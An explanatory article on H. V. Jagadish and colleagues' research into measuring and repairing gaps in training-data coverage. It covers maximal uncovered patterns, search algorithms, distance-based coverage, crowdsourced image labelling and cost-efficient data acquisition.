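# H. V. Jagadish's work on dataset coverage and gaps in training data

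## What it means for a dataset to cover a group

Dataset coverage measures whether a dataset has enough examples of each group that an analysis will deal with. It matters mainly in machine learning, where a program called a model learns rules from past examples and uses them to make predictions about new cases. A model trained on data with very few Hispanic women has little basis for predictions about them. H. V. Jagadish, a database researcher at the University of Michigan, has worked on coverage since 2018 with Abolfazl Asudeh, who later moved to the University of Illinois Chicago, and various co-authors. Jagadish directed MIDAS, Michigan's data science institute, from 2019 to 2025. According to MIDAS's *Trustworthy by Design*, he also led a $2.5 million project, funded by the US National Science Foundation, on inequities in how people collect, model and use data. Coverage is a narrow part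 of that agenda, and Jagadish told MIDAS that data equity "isn't just about representation".

### Found data

The founding paper, *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* by Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, appeared in 2019 at ICDE, a database conference. It concerns analysts who work with found data, meaning data whose collection they controlled little or not at all. Someone who runs a survey or an experiment can decide beforehand how many people of each kind to recruit, but most analysts cannot. The usual advice is that training data should follow the same distribution as the cases the model will be used on. Jagadish and his coauthors think the data must also include enough examples from the less common categories for the model to handle those categories well.

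They illustrate the point with three product failures, which they blame on sparse training data. In 2015 Google's photo app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. A Nikon camera's blink warning mistook East Asian people's open eyes for closed ones. HP webcams failed to detect Black faces.

The evidence for this reading is good in Google's case. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reports that two former employees who had worked on the technology gave the same explanation, and that the company still blocked the label eight years after the incident. The evidence is weaker for the cameras. HP's spokesman, quoted in The Register's *HP probes 'racist' webcams* (2009), pointed to poor foreground lighting, which leaves too little contrast around the eyes. TIME's *Are Face-Detection Cameras Racist?*, which the authors cite for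 the Nikon story, attributes the blink problem to resolution, because the software shrinks each image before analysing it and an eye may be only a few pixels wide. Nikon did not tell TIME how the feature worked. More East Asian faces in the training data may or may not have helped.

If race were the only thing that mattered, Google could have counted the photographs in each of a handful of categories beforehand. Asudeh and his co-authors took on the difficulty that people differ in many respects at once, so a dataset can include few people with a particular combination of attributes even when it includes many people with each attribute.

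### Patterns, coverage and maximal uncovered patterns

The dataset is a table in which each row is a record, such as one person, and each column is an attribute. The user picks the attributes over which to check coverage, such as sex, race and age, and leaves out the column that the model will learn to predict. Each chosen attribute must take a small number of distinct values, so the user first groups ages into bands. A later variant for numerical attributes, point coverage, uses distances instead.

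Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) wrote a longer version of the paper as a technical report with the same title. Its main example is COMPAS, a dataset describing 6,889 people in the criminal justice system. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica published the data during an investigation into racial bias in tools that predict re-offending. The researchers use four attributes, in this order: sex (two values), age (four bands), race (four values) and marital status (seven values).

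A pattern is a string with one position for each attribute. Each position holds either a specific value or an X, which allows any value. If 1 in the first position means female and 2 in the third means Hispanic, the pattern for Hispanic women is 1X2X. A record t matches a pattern P if, for every position i, either P[i] = X or P[i] = t[i]. The coverage of P, cov(P), is the number of records that match it. COMPAS has 100 Hispanic women, so cov(1X2X) = 100.

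Whether 100 is enough depends on the coverage threshold τ, which the user sets. A pattern P is covered if cov(P) ≥ τ and uncovered otherwise.

The level of a pattern is the number of attributes it fixes. Women (1XXX) is a level 1 pattern, Hispanic women (1X2X) is level 2, and the all-X pattern, which matches every record, is level 0. Replacing one fixed value with X gives a parent of the pattern, so the parents of 1X2X are 1XXX, all women, and XX2X, all Hispanics. Fixing one more attribute gives a child. The pattern for Hispanic women has eleven children, four that add an age band and seven that add a marital status.

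Any record that matches a child pattern also matches its parent, so coverage never rises as a pattern gets more specific. If a pattern is uncovered, every pattern beneath it is too. A full list of uncovered patterns would therefore include many that follow from others on the list. Even these four attributes allow 3 × 5 × 5 × 8 = 600 patterns, since each attribute can take any of its values or X.

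Jagadish and his colleagues therefore look only for the most general gaps. A maximal uncovered pattern, or MUP, is a pattern P with cov(P) < τ whose parents P′ all have cov(P′) ≥ τ. *MithraCoverage* (2020), which describes a web tool that Jin, Xu and colleagues built with Asudeh and Jagadish, gives the standard example of a dataset with enough women and enough Hispanics but too few Hispanic women. Checking the sex and race columns separately would not reveal this gap. Hispanic women under 30 would also be uncovered, but that pattern is not maximal because its parent, Hispanic women, is already uncovered.

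In a small example from the 2019 paper, τ = 1 and the dataset has three yes-or-no attributes and five records (010, 001, 000, 011 and 001). No record has a 1 in the first position, so nine patterns are uncovered, from 1XX down to 111. Only 1XX is an MUP, so the definition shortens the list from nine patterns to one.

Some MUPs are harmless. No dataset will contain pregnant men, and few will contain teenagers with graduate degrees. Asudeh and colleagues want a domain expert to rule out such combinations, and they call the remaining MUPs material. They then summarize a dataset's coverage by its maximum covered level λ, the largest number such that every material MUP has a level above λ. If the broadest material gap is a combination of two values, such as Hispanic women, λ is 1.

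λ reflects a judgement that gaps in broad groups do more damage than gaps in narrow ones. The authors consider a shortage of Black men more serious than a shortage of single Black men over sixty. However, level measures breadth only roughly. In COMPAS, Hispanic women and widowed Hispanics (XX23) are both at level 2, but Hispanic women account for 28 of the 224 possible combinations of values and widowed Hispanics for only 8. The authors offer this number, the value count, as an alternative to level for users who want a finer measure.

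### How many records are enough

The definitions above depend on τ but do not set its value. Asudeh and colleagues treat it as an input that the user should choose by statistical analysis, much as experimenters calculate how many subjects they need to detect an effect reliably. As a default, they use the statistical rule of thumb of about 30, and they cite Seymour Sudman's recommendation, in his 1976 textbook on sampling, of 20 to 50 per "minor subgroup". They add that their own experiments on model accuracy pointed to a similar figure.

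These numbers come from survey research. Israel's *Determining Sample Size* (1992), a guide for people who evaluate public programmes, gives Sudman's rule for comparing subgroups within a sample, which is at least 100 elements for each major group and 20 to 50 for each minor one. It recommends a sample of 200 to 500 for work closer to fitting a model, such as multiple regression. Thirty is a small number even for an opinion poll. *Measuring Sub Group Preferences* (2022), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, gives the example of a statewide poll of 1,000 adults that reaches 30 Asian respondents. The sampling error is plus or minus 18 percentage points for those respondents, against 3 for the whole sample. A model may well need more data on a group than a poll does, because it has to learn how several attributes combine to predict an outcome, while the poll only estimates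 a single percentage.

It makes sense to leave τ open because the right value depends on how people will use the data, as Lin, Guan and colleagues point out in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage in Databases with Multiple Relations* (2020), a later paper with Asudeh and Jagadish. But the choice of τ can determine whether a group counts as covered. The technical report sets τ to 10 when it examines COMPAS, the *MithraCoverage* demonstration suggests 100, and *Chameleon* (2024), which applies the same definitions to images and other kinds of data, gives 50 as an example. The 100 Hispanic women in COMPAS are covered at all three thresholds, but would not be at 101. The two widowed Hispanic people in the file are not covered at any of the three.

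Asudeh and colleagues also use one threshold, τ, for every pattern, broad or narrow, although Sudman's rule has separate figures for major and minor groups. They acknowledge the simplification and leave better ways of choosing τ to future work.

### Representative samples, balanced groups and fair models

A representative dataset can fail to cover a small group, because a random sample reproduces the proportions of the population, including the small ones. *Representation Bias in Data*, a literature review by Shahbazi, Lin, Asudeh and Jagadish (2021), gives the example of medical data on adults aged 18 to 60, of whom pregnant people may make up 5%. Even flawless sampling leaves a model with few of them to learn from. A group with share p of the population contributes about n × p of n records, so a group of 3% needs a random sample of nearly 1,700 to reach τ = 50. Intersections of groups are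 smaller, so they need larger samples. AAPOR's poll has 60 Hispanic respondents, which is enough at τ = 50, but if half of them are women, it has only about 30 Hispanic women, too few to be covered. A dataset can also cover every small group without mirroring the population, if its owner deliberately recruits extra people from those groups.

Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi, three Yale researchers working independently of Jagadish's group, defined representation rate, a measure of balance between groups, in *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias* (2019). A dataset has representation rate r for an attribute such as sex if the share of any one group divided by the share of any other is at least r. Perfect balance gives r = 1. A common relaxation is r = 0.8, after the "80% rule" that US labour law uses to detect discrimination in employment.

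Shahbazi and colleagues compare representation rate and coverage on a dataset of 1,000 men and women. If the required ratio is 0.8, whichever sex has fewer records needs at least 445, since 445 divided by 555 is just over 0.8. Coverage with τ = 100 requires 100 records of each sex, whatever the ratio. With ten times as much data, the first requirement would rise to 4,445 and the second would stay at 100. More random sampling can therefore fix inadequate coverage, but not a representation rate that is too low because the population itself is unbalanced. The review gives the US population as about 7% Asian and 75% White, a ratio below 0.1, and a representative sample of any size will have roughly that ratio.

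The same authors conclude that representation rate gives stronger guarantees for later uses of the data and is harder to achieve. This is true for a dataset of 1,000 people and one attribute with two values, but not in general. A dataset of five men and five women is perfectly balanced but has far too few people to meet any of the thresholds above.

Most research on algorithmic fairness measures what a model does. Statistical parity requires a model to give favourable predictions to different groups at about the same rate. Equalized odds requires a model's error rates to be about the same across groups among people with the same true outcome. Both measures need a model's predictions, whereas coverage can be measured without a model. Shahbazi and colleagues defend this separation by arguing that a dataset is a product in its own right, which many people may use for different purposes.

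Coverage counts a group's records without using the outcome column, so a group can be covered even if all its records have the same outcome. A model would then learn nothing about what separates one outcome from the other within that group. Coverage also doesn't guarantee accuracy, which has to be tested separately.

### Why groups go missing

Representation bias is the under-representation in the data of part of the population on which a model will be used. Shahbazi and colleagues say that researchers have no agreed list of its causes, and trace it to one or more of the following:

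- Historical bias, where the data faithfully record an unequal world. An image search for American chief executives returns mostly men, and women run only 8.1% of Fortune 500 companies.
- Skew in the population itself, where a group is simply small and nobody has discriminated. The Asian share of the US population is their example.
- Bias in sampling, which includes selection and self-selection. A researcher who mails a questionnaire only to addresses near downtown Chicago has selected badly. One who mails it to the whole city may still hear only from the sort of people who answer questionnaires.

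A better sampling plan can correct the Chicago survey, but a group that is small in the population will stay small in the data unless someone deliberately collects more of it. The authors say that whether image search results should reflect the current makeup of boardrooms depends on the application.

A coverage count cannot distinguish between these causes, but it can still be useful. Lin and colleagues imagine an insurer that wants to predict serious accidents from British road safety records and finds few involving young people in new cars. This may be because most young people cannot afford a new car, but the insurer would still be wrong to assume that those who can will drive like young people in old cars.

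## How gaps in a dataset are found

### Why counting every group fails

The simplest way to find every gap is to count the records in every group, and Asudeh and colleagues start from this method in their 2019 paper. A program reads through the data once and counts the records that match each pattern. It then compares the uncovered patterns in pairs and discards any that is a narrower case of another, which leaves the maximal uncovered patterns (MUPs).

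The method fails because it needs too many counters. Attributes with c1 to cd values give (c1 + 1) × … × (cd + 1) patterns, where the extra 1 in each factor is for the X. COMPAS had only 600 patterns, but 17 yes-or-no attributes give 3^17, about 129 million, and 35 give about 5 × 10^16. In the researchers' performance tests, the method never finished within the time limit.

A more efficient algorithm can avoid most of this counting, but it can't be fast on every dataset, because the list of MUPs can be exponentially long. Asudeh and colleagues prove this in the technical report with an artificial dataset of n records and n yes-or-no attributes, where n is even. The first record has a 1 only in the first position, the second only in the second, and so on. The threshold τ is n/2 + 1.

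Only one record has a 1 in any given position, so each of the n patterns that fix a single 1 is an MUP. A pattern that fixes m positions at 0 excludes exactly m records, so its coverage is n − m. With n/2 zeros the coverage is n/2, one short of τ, and changing any of the zeros to an X raises it to τ. Each choice of n/2 positions therefore gives another MUP. With n = 20, a table of 20 records has 184,776 MUPs.

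In the worst case, the number of MUPs grows exponentially, and an algorithm needs at least enough time to write them all out. No algorithm can therefore guarantee to list all MUPs in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the dataset. The technical report puts the worst-case number too high, at more than 2^n, but this error doesn't affect the theorem. Real datasets usually have far fewer MUPs than uncovered patterns, so a search that skips most patterns can still work well.

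### The pattern graph

Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish arrange the patterns in a pattern graph to decide which ones to skip. Each pattern is a node linked to its parents and children, and the levels run from the all-X pattern at the top to the fully specified patterns at the bottom.

The five-record example from the previous section (010, 001, 000, 011 and 001, with τ = 1) has a graph of 27 patterns. XXX is at the top, followed by six patterns at level 1, twelve at level 2 and eight at level 3. The only MUP is 1XX, so the eight narrower patterns below it are also uncovered: 1X0, 1X1, 10X, 11X, 100, 101, 110 and 111.

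Coverage never rises as a pattern gets narrower, so a single count can show whether many patterns are covered. If a pattern is uncovered, so are all the narrower patterns below it, and any pattern above a covered one is also covered. For example, a program that has found no records for 1XX doesn't need to count the eight patterns below it.

The program can also count matching records quickly. It first merges identical records, which leaves 000, 001, 010 and 011 in the example, with counts of 1, 2, 1 and 1. For each value of each attribute, it stores a string of bits showing which of these combinations have that value. To count 0X1, it takes the string for a 0 in the first position (1111) and the string for a 1 in the third (0101), and finds the places where both have a 1. These correspond to 001 and 011, so the coverage of 0X1 is 2 + 1 = 3.

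### Searching from the top, the bottom and the middle

PATTERN-BREAKER works from the top down, one level at a time. If a pattern is covered, the algorithm generates narrower patterns from it. If a pattern is uncovered and all its parents are covered, the algorithm records it as an MUP and does not search below it. Most patterns have several parents, so to avoid generating the same pattern repeatedly, the algorithm fills in only the X's to the right of a pattern's last fixed value. For example, 0XX leads to 00X, 01X, 0X0 and 0X1, while X1X leads only to X10 and X11. In the example, PATTERN-BREAKER counts 19 of the 27 patterns and skips the eight below 1XX.

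PATTERN-COMBINER works from the bottom up. It counts the fully specified patterns in one pass over the data, then adds these counts to get those of broader patterns, since cov(1XX) = cov(1X0) + cov(1X1). It moves up only from uncovered patterns, because every pattern above a covered one is also covered. An uncovered pattern whose parents are all covered is an MUP. On the same example, it counts 13 patterns: the eight at the bottom, four at level 2 and then 1XX.

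PATTERN-BREAKER has to pass through the covered patterns before it reaches a gap, so it is slow when most of the graph is covered, while PATTERN-COMBINER is fast. The reverse is true when most of the graph is uncovered. Both are slow when the MUPs are in the middle of the graph, where they often are. In a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes and τ = 50, Asudeh and colleagues found several thousand MUPs, about half of them at levels 5 and 6.

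Their third algorithm, DEEPDIVER, follows one path down until it reaches an uncovered pattern, then climbs to the MUP above it. The authors illustrate this on the five-record example with a path from XXX to X0X to 10X. The first two are covered and 10X is not. But 10X is not an MUP, because one of its parents, 1XX, is also uncovered. DEEPDIVER moves up to 1XX, finds that its only parent, XXX, is covered, and records 1XX as an MUP. Nothing above or below an MUP can be another MUP, so it removes those patterns from the search and continues elsewhere. (The path is only an illustration. DEEPDIVER uses the same left-to-right rule as PATTERN-BREAKER, which would not generate 10X from X0X.)

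The researchers ran all three algorithms on up to a million Airbnb listings, whose attributes are mostly yes-or-no facts such as whether a property has a washer. With 17 attributes, each algorithm finished in under two minutes. Dataset size made little difference because the work depends mainly on the number of patterns. In a separate test with 15 attributes, they varied τ from a single record to 10,000. As τ rose, PATTERN-BREAKER sped up and PATTERN-COMBINER slowed down, but DEEPDIVER was at least as fast as both throughout.

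They also adapted Apriori, a standard algorithm for finding items that shoppers often buy together. It took 516 seconds at one of these thresholds and under 100 seconds at only one other. Apriori treats every value as a separate item, so it also considers impossible combinations, such as a property that both has and lacks a washer.

For 35 attributes, the researchers searched only levels 1 and 2, which contain 2,450 of the 5 × 10^16 patterns in the full graph. DEEPDIVER took about 10 seconds to search them. This restriction fits their view that broad gaps matter most, but the search can't find a gap that appears only when three attributes combine.

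The threshold in the 17- and 35-attribute tests is given as 1% of the records in the paper's text but 0.1% in the captions, which for a million listings means τ = 10,000 or τ = 1,000. Both are far above the rule of thumb of 30. Since the threshold changes where the MUPs are, these run times don't show exactly how long a search with τ = 30 would take.

### Data spread over several tables

All three algorithms assume that the dataset is a single table, but organisations usually keep their data in databases with many tables. Lin and colleagues extended the search to these databases in 2020. In the British road safety data, for example, one table describes accidents and another describes the vehicles involved, so a program has to match rows from both to count young drivers in new cars on wet roads.

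Building the combined table in advance takes a lot of computing resources. In the researchers' largest test, six tables from the film database IMDb combine into 135 million rows. The researchers instead store a join index, a list of which rows in one table go with which rows in another. They also keep a string of bits for each attribute value, as in the single-table method. Each vehicle record belongs to one accident, so they can stretch the accident table's bit strings to the length of the vehicle table and combine conditions from both tables. When rows on both sides can have many matches, stretching is inefficient, so the program scans the join index instead. For IMDb, the program built the join index and the bit strings in about 36 seconds, and the strings took 0.44 gigabytes of memory.

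Lin and her co-authors also designed a search called P-WALK. It starts with the patterns that have the most parents and children, because counting one of those is likely to show whether the most other patterns are covered. On the road data with low thresholds, P-WALK needed less than a sixtieth as many counts as the three earlier algorithms.

A coverage check only has to determine whether a count reaches τ, so a sample of the data may be enough. Plain random sampling is a poor choice because it can miss the small groups the check is meant to find. One of the paper's samplers keeps all records from combinations that have fewer than 30 records and takes a fraction of the rest. Another, for joining two large tables, selects rows by the value that links them, so that matching rows enter the sample together. The researchers report at least 96% accuracy in identifying MUPs, even with samples as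 small as one hundred-thousandth of the IMDb data. If they measured accuracy over all patterns, the figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that found no MUPs would be right about most patterns.

### Numerical attributes

Grouping numbers into bands can separate similar people. If "young" ends at 35, a 35-year-old and a 36-year-old fall into different groups. *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes* (Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues, 2021), which Jagadish co-wrote, uses distances instead of bands.

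Jagadish and his coauthors rescale every attribute to run from 0 to 1, so that each record is a point in a square, a cube or a higher-dimensional equivalent. A point q is covered if at least k records lie within distance ρ of it. The point q can be any combination of values, whether or not the dataset has a record there. The uncovered region is the set of all points that fail this test. Someone building a model can inspect this region beforehand, and a program can later warn users when they ask for a prediction inside it.

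With two attributes, Jagadish and his coauthors can find the uncovered region exactly, using a k-th order Voronoi diagram. An ordinary Voronoi diagram divides the plane into cells according to which record is nearest, while a k-th order diagram uses the k nearest records. Drawing a circle of radius ρ around every record would also show the region, since a point is covered if it lies inside at least k circles, but the circles cut the square into too many pieces.

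Within one of these cells, a point is covered exactly when all k of the cell's records are within ρ of it. If one of them is farther away, so is every record outside the cell's set, which leaves fewer than k close enough. The covered part of a cell is therefore where all k circles of radius ρ around its records overlap. Finding the whole covered region takes time at most proportional to k² × n × log n. Checking a new point afterwards takes time proportional to k + log n, because the program only has to find the point's cell and measure k distances. The implementation that Asudeh and colleagues used handled up to 10,000 records within a few minutes.

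The number of cells grows too quickly as attributes are added, so Jagadish and his coauthors approximate the uncovered region by sampling. The program picks random points, checks whether each is covered, and trains a classifier to tell covered points from uncovered ones. It tests the classifier on a separate set of random points and doubles the sample until the error is small enough, which was 1% in most experiments. A decision tree then describes the uncovered region to the user as ranges of values. The method took a few minutes on about half a million flight records with three attributes, but Jagadish and his coauthors warn that it may not scale to very many attributes.

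The 1% error is a share of the whole space, which can make it misleading. The flight data left more than 98% of the space uncovered, so a 1% error could in principle affect half of the covered part.

### Choosing the distance

The authors leave ρ and k to the user's knowledge of the subject but offer rules of thumb. They suggest about 30 for k, as they did for τ. For ρ, they imagine the n records spread evenly through the space. A region that holds k of them would then have volume k/n on average. They allow c times that volume, where c is a small constant such as 2, and choose the radius of a sphere that has it:

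ρ = (1/√π) × (c × k × Γ(d/2 + 1) / n)^(1/d)

In this formula, d is the number of attributes and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For n = 10,000, k = 30, d = 2 and c = 2, Γ(2) = 1 and ρ is about 0.044. With eight attributes and the same n, k and c, ρ is about 0.44, nearly half the range of every attribute. Records that far apart may have little in common, so with many attributes a point can count as covered under the formula even when no record closely resembles it. The paper's experiments mostly used fixed values of ρ, 0.1 for two attributes and 0.15 for more.

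They also suggest deciding in advance what share of the space should be uncovered, such as 10%, and searching for the ρ that gives that share. This finds the emptiest parts of the space, but it can't show whether a dataset is good enough, because every dataset will have the same share uncovered.

### A test of binning

Jagadish and his coauthors tested whether measuring coverage by distance was worth the extra effort by comparing it with binning on 900 records of latitude, longitude and altitude from a Danish road network. They divided each attribute into equal bins and ran DEEPDIVER, choosing the count threshold that best matched the true uncovered region for ρ = 0.02 and k = 10. They then checked 100 points from the road data. With every number of bins they tried, binning misclassified more than 58% of the uncovered points as covered. Adding bins reduced the error at first, but beyond six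 per attribute it rose again, to as much as 92%.

DEEPDIVER counts all the records in a bin, even if many are in one corner and none are near a point in the opposite corner. Smaller bins reduce this problem, but each holds fewer records, so the threshold has to be lower. The authors attribute the later rise in errors to these low thresholds.

The test put binning at a disadvantage, however, because it used a very small radius of 0.02. With ten bins per attribute, each cell has about 30 times the volume of a sphere of that radius. The paper's own formula would give a radius of about 0.17 for this dataset. The result shows that coarse bins can't reproduce a very fine measure of distance, but the mismatch might be smaller at a more ordinary radius.

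### Images and text

All of these methods require each record's attributes, but collections of photographs usually aren't labeled by race or sex. Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh, working without Jagadish, ask paid online workers to supply the missing labels in *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* (2023).

Software could label the images more cheaply, but it may mislabel the groups in question. The authors tried DeepFace, a face-analysis program, on 3,000 faces, of which 20 were women's. With one setting, it labelled about 97% of the faces correctly, but only 8% of the faces it labelled female were women's.

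Asking workers about many images at once saves money. A worker sees up to 50 faces and answers whether any of them is a woman. If the answer is no, the program discards the whole set. If it is yes, the program splits the set in half and asks again. When one half has no women, the other must have at least one, so the program can skip that question. It stops once it has found τ separate sets with a woman in each, which proves that women are covered, or once it has resolved every image. Proving that a group is uncovered usually takes more work, because any unchecked image might still belong to it.

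Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, checked whether a set of 1,522 photographs, 215 of them of women, contained at least 50 photographs of women (τ = 50). This took 74 questions, compared with 342 when asking about one image at a time. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer was used. Across all the trials, 1.36% of individual answers were wrong.

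Mousavi and colleagues show that the number of questions grows at most in proportion to N/n + τ × log n, for N images in sets of n. They give an upper bound of 115 for this test, but they calculated it with a base-10 logarithm. The procedure repeatedly halves sets, so the logarithm should be base 2, which gives about 313. To check combinations such as race and sex, they run the procedure on the narrowest groups and add up the counts, as PATTERN-COMBINER does.

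DataEval, a software library for checking datasets, can find gaps without group labels. It uses a neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that similar images have embeddings that are close together. It then flags images with too few neighbours. DataEval's *Coverage* gives the example of a dataset with plenty of cows but only one or two on beaches, a gap that checking the dataset's labels would probably miss.

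DataEval has two ways of setting the distance, one of which is the 2021 formula for ρ with c = 2. Its documentation is inconsistent about the source. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage* credits a 2022 paper by Ting and co-authors and does not list the work by Asudeh and Jagadish, but a function reference for one version of DataEval links to their 2021 paper and states that the implementation is based on it.

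DataEval checks only the images already in the dataset, whereas point coverage applies to every possible point. If a dataset has no images of cows on beaches, DataEval has nothing to flag. The results also depend on the network that produces the embeddings, which may carry its own social biases, according to DataEval. The check does not show why an image is isolated, so a person has to look at the flagged images and work out what they have in common.

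Mousavi and colleagues offer little guidance on text. They mention it as another area where poor representation has caused harm, but they describe earlier coverage methods as limited to tables and test their own only on images. Both approaches could in principle work on text, since embeddings exist for text too. Asking workers would probably cost more, because reading 50 documents takes much longer than looking at 50 faces. Readers also often can't tell which group an author belongs to.

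## How gaps are filled or disclosed

### The smallest repair

An analyst can fill gaps in a dataset by collecting more records. Each new record costs something to buy or gather, clean, store and index, so Asudeh and colleagues try to add as few as possible. Given a dataset, its material MUPs and a target λ, their coverage enhancement problem is to find the smallest set of new records that raises the maximum covered level to at least λ.

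Setting a target level λ limits the number of gaps to fill. In the sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings, which had several thousand maximal uncovered patterns (MUPs), only one MUP was at level 1 and fewer than forty were at level 2. A user who chooses λ = 2 can leave the thousands of narrower gaps unfilled.

To reach a target λ, the user has to cover every uncovered pattern at level λ, not just the MUPs among them. In the five-record example from earlier (τ = 1), no record starts with a 1, and the only MUP is 1XX. Adding the record 100 covers it, but 11X and 1X1 still have no matching records, so λ is only 1. To reach λ = 2, the user has to cover four patterns (10X, 11X, 1X0 and 1X1), and the two records 100 and 111 cover them all. Reaching λ = 3 takes four new records.

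Choosing which records to collect is a hitting set problem, which asks for the fewest elements that include at least one member of every set in a collection. Here the elements are the possible records, and each uncovered pattern at level λ stands for the set of records that match it. Asudeh and colleagues give an example with three attributes that each take the values 0, 1 and 2, where XX1 and 0XX are uncovered and λ = 1. Each pattern matches 9 of the 27 possible records. Someone who handled the patterns separately might collect two records, but the single record 001 matches both patterns.

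Asudeh and colleagues argue that coverage enhancement, like hitting set, is NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP. Their proof starts from vertex cover, an NP-hard problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link has a chosen point on at least one end. They turn each link into a yes-or-no attribute and each point into a record with a 1 for each of its links. They add three records of all 0s and set τ = 3 and λ = 1. Every link has two ends, so exactly two records have a 1 for each attribute, one fewer than τ requires. The new records that fill these gaps are supposed to correspond to the chosen points.

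The proof is flawed, because one new record with a 1 in every position would fill all the gaps, whatever the network looks like. It holds if users may add only copies of records already in the table, which the validation rules described below could require. The practical method doesn't depend on the proof, since it only computes an approximate answer.

The greedy method repeatedly picks the record that matches the most uncovered patterns until every pattern is covered. It may pick more records than necessary, but the ratio to the minimum grows at most logarithmically with the number of patterns. For 1,000 patterns, it picks at most about 7.5 times the minimum.

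The program builds records one attribute at a time, because trying every possible record at each step would be slow. It keeps a string of bits showing which patterns the partial record can still match. In an example with six patterns and five attributes, the string starts as 111111. Setting the first attribute to 1 rules out the fourth pattern, which leaves 111011, and setting the second to 2 rules out the sixth, which leaves 111010. Once the program has found a record that matches three patterns, it can abandon any partial record whose string has fewer than three 1s left. Here it picks 02011, which matches three patterns, and then needs only 02111 and 10201 to match the rest.

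Asudeh and colleagues tested the method on a million Airbnb listings with 13 attributes. It finished within a few seconds at every threshold they tried and for every target from λ = 3 to λ = 6. A direct implementation of the same greedy idea finished within the time limit in only one setting.

The greedy method doesn't determine how many records of each kind to collect. It crosses a pattern off after a single match, which is enough only if the pattern is one record short of τ. COMPAS has two widowed Hispanic people, so at τ = 10 that pattern needs eight more. A user could keep collecting each recommended kind of record until all the patterns it matches reach τ. This would fill the gaps, though perhaps not with the fewest records. A more complete program would match each pattern as many times as needed to reach τ. This problem is known as set multicover, and greedy methods exist for it too.

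### What a person has to decide

Without constraints, the program could recommend records of people who can't exist. Asudeh and colleagues therefore ask a domain expert to write validation rules, each listing a combination of values to avoid, such as {gender = male, pregnant = true}. The program checks the rules every time it adds a value to a partial record, so it never recommends a forbidden combination. The expert also sets the target level.

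On COMPAS, with τ = 10 and the same four attributes as before, every single value is covered, but there are 65 MUPs. Nineteen are at level 2, and levels 3 and 4 have 23 each. The researchers set λ = 2 and wrote two rules, one excluding people of unknown marital status and the other excluding anyone under 20 who is not single. The program then recommended collecting five kinds of people:

- widowed people over 60 of other races (those not recorded as African-American, Caucasian or Hispanic)
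- widowed Hispanic people aged 20 to 40
- people over 60 with a "significant other"
- divorced people of other races
- widowed people of other races

Each entry leaves some attributes open, which gives the collector more freedom. In all five, the person can be a man or a woman. The last entry looks redundant, since anyone who fits the first also fits the last, and the method as described should have crossed that pattern off.

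The list is short, but it may be hard to act on, because an analyst can't recruit more widowed defendants over 60. Asudeh and colleagues couldn't collect new records themselves, so to test the effect of adding data, they removed Hispanic women's records from the training set and put them back in stages (see the next section).

### MithraCoverage

Jin and colleagues built the search and the repair method into their web tool, MithraCoverage. The user uploads a table and picks the attributes of interest, and the tool can group continuous values such as age into bands. The user then sets τ and the highest level to search, and lists invalid combinations with autocomplete. In the COMPAS demonstration, τ is 100, the search stops at level 3, and the invalid combinations include divorced people under 15.

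The tool uses DEEPDIVER to find the MUPs and displays them as a tree. Each node is one attribute value, coloured by attribute, and each path from root to leaf is one MUP. A repair button shows the smallest set of records that the greedy method recommends for a chosen level.

After loading additional data, the user sees a bar chart of the number of MUPs at each level before and after, and a list of the MUPs that have disappeared or are new. Extra data can create MUPs. In the five-record example, adding the record 100 removes the MUP 1XX, but 11X and 1X1 then become MUPs because all their parents are now covered. The number of MUPs rises from one to two even though the dataset has improved. A user who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the dataset had got worse, so it helps to compare the counts level by level.

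### Buying records from several sources

MithraCoverage recommends what to collect, but not where to find it. *Tailoring Data Source Distributions for Fairness-aware Data Integration* (Nargesian, Asudeh and Jagadish, 2021) studies the cheapest way to get a required number of records from each group when an analyst can draw on several existing sources, each with its own mix of groups and its own price. A follow-up that Jagadish co-wrote, *Data distribution tailoring revisited* (Chang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a company building a loan model for a Texas bank. About 40% of the company's data describes white men and only 15% describes non-white women. The company wants 1,000 records, a quarter from each of four groups defined by race and sex, and can query outside sources for them. A coverage check can supply such target counts.

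In their basic model, the analyst pays for one random record at a time and keeps it if its group is still short. Suppose that both sources charge 1 per record. Source A has 40% of its records from group 1 and 60% from group 2, source B has 10% and 90%, and the analyst needs one record from each group. If only group 1 is missing, A is the better source, at an expected cost of 1/0.4 = 2.5. If only group 2 is missing, B is better, at 1/0.9 = 1.111. The expected total cost then depends on where the analyst starts:

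- Starting with A costs 1 + 0.4 × 1.111 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 2.944.
- Starting with B costs 1 + 0.1 × 1.111 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.361.

The analyst should therefore start with A. A program can find the best choice for larger orders in the same way, building up from smaller ones, but it needs a table entry for every combination of remaining counts, which means nearly four billion entries for four groups of 250.

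For large orders, Nargesian and her coauthors proposed a shortcut: pursue the group that is most expensive to find, and keep any useful records from other groups that turn up along the way. They presented this as optimal for two groups when all sources cost the same, but Chang and colleagues show that it isn't. In an example with two sources, an order for one record from group 1 and eleven from group 2 costs 13.06 on average if the analyst pursues the rare group first, and 13.01 if the common group comes first. The difference is tiny in this case, but the rule is flawed because it ignores how many records of each group are still missing. Chang and colleagues' replacement, RatioColl, multiplies the cost of finding one record from a group by the number still needed, and pursues the group with the highest result.

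If the analyst doesn't know what each source contains, the program has to learn this while buying records. It uses some purchases to test the sources and makes the rest from whichever source looks best so far. Chang and colleagues recommend doing all the testing at the start, since the number of records needed gives a rough idea of how long the buying will last.

They tested the strategies on 18 million US flights, treating 11 airlines as sources and asking for 100 flights to each of 51 destinations. RatioColl cost less than the 2021 shortcut, and both cost less than picking sources at random. On COMPAS, which they split into 24 small monthly sources, both strategies did worse than random choice because the strategies kept drawing people already collected. Versions that accounted for duplicates did slightly better than random choice.

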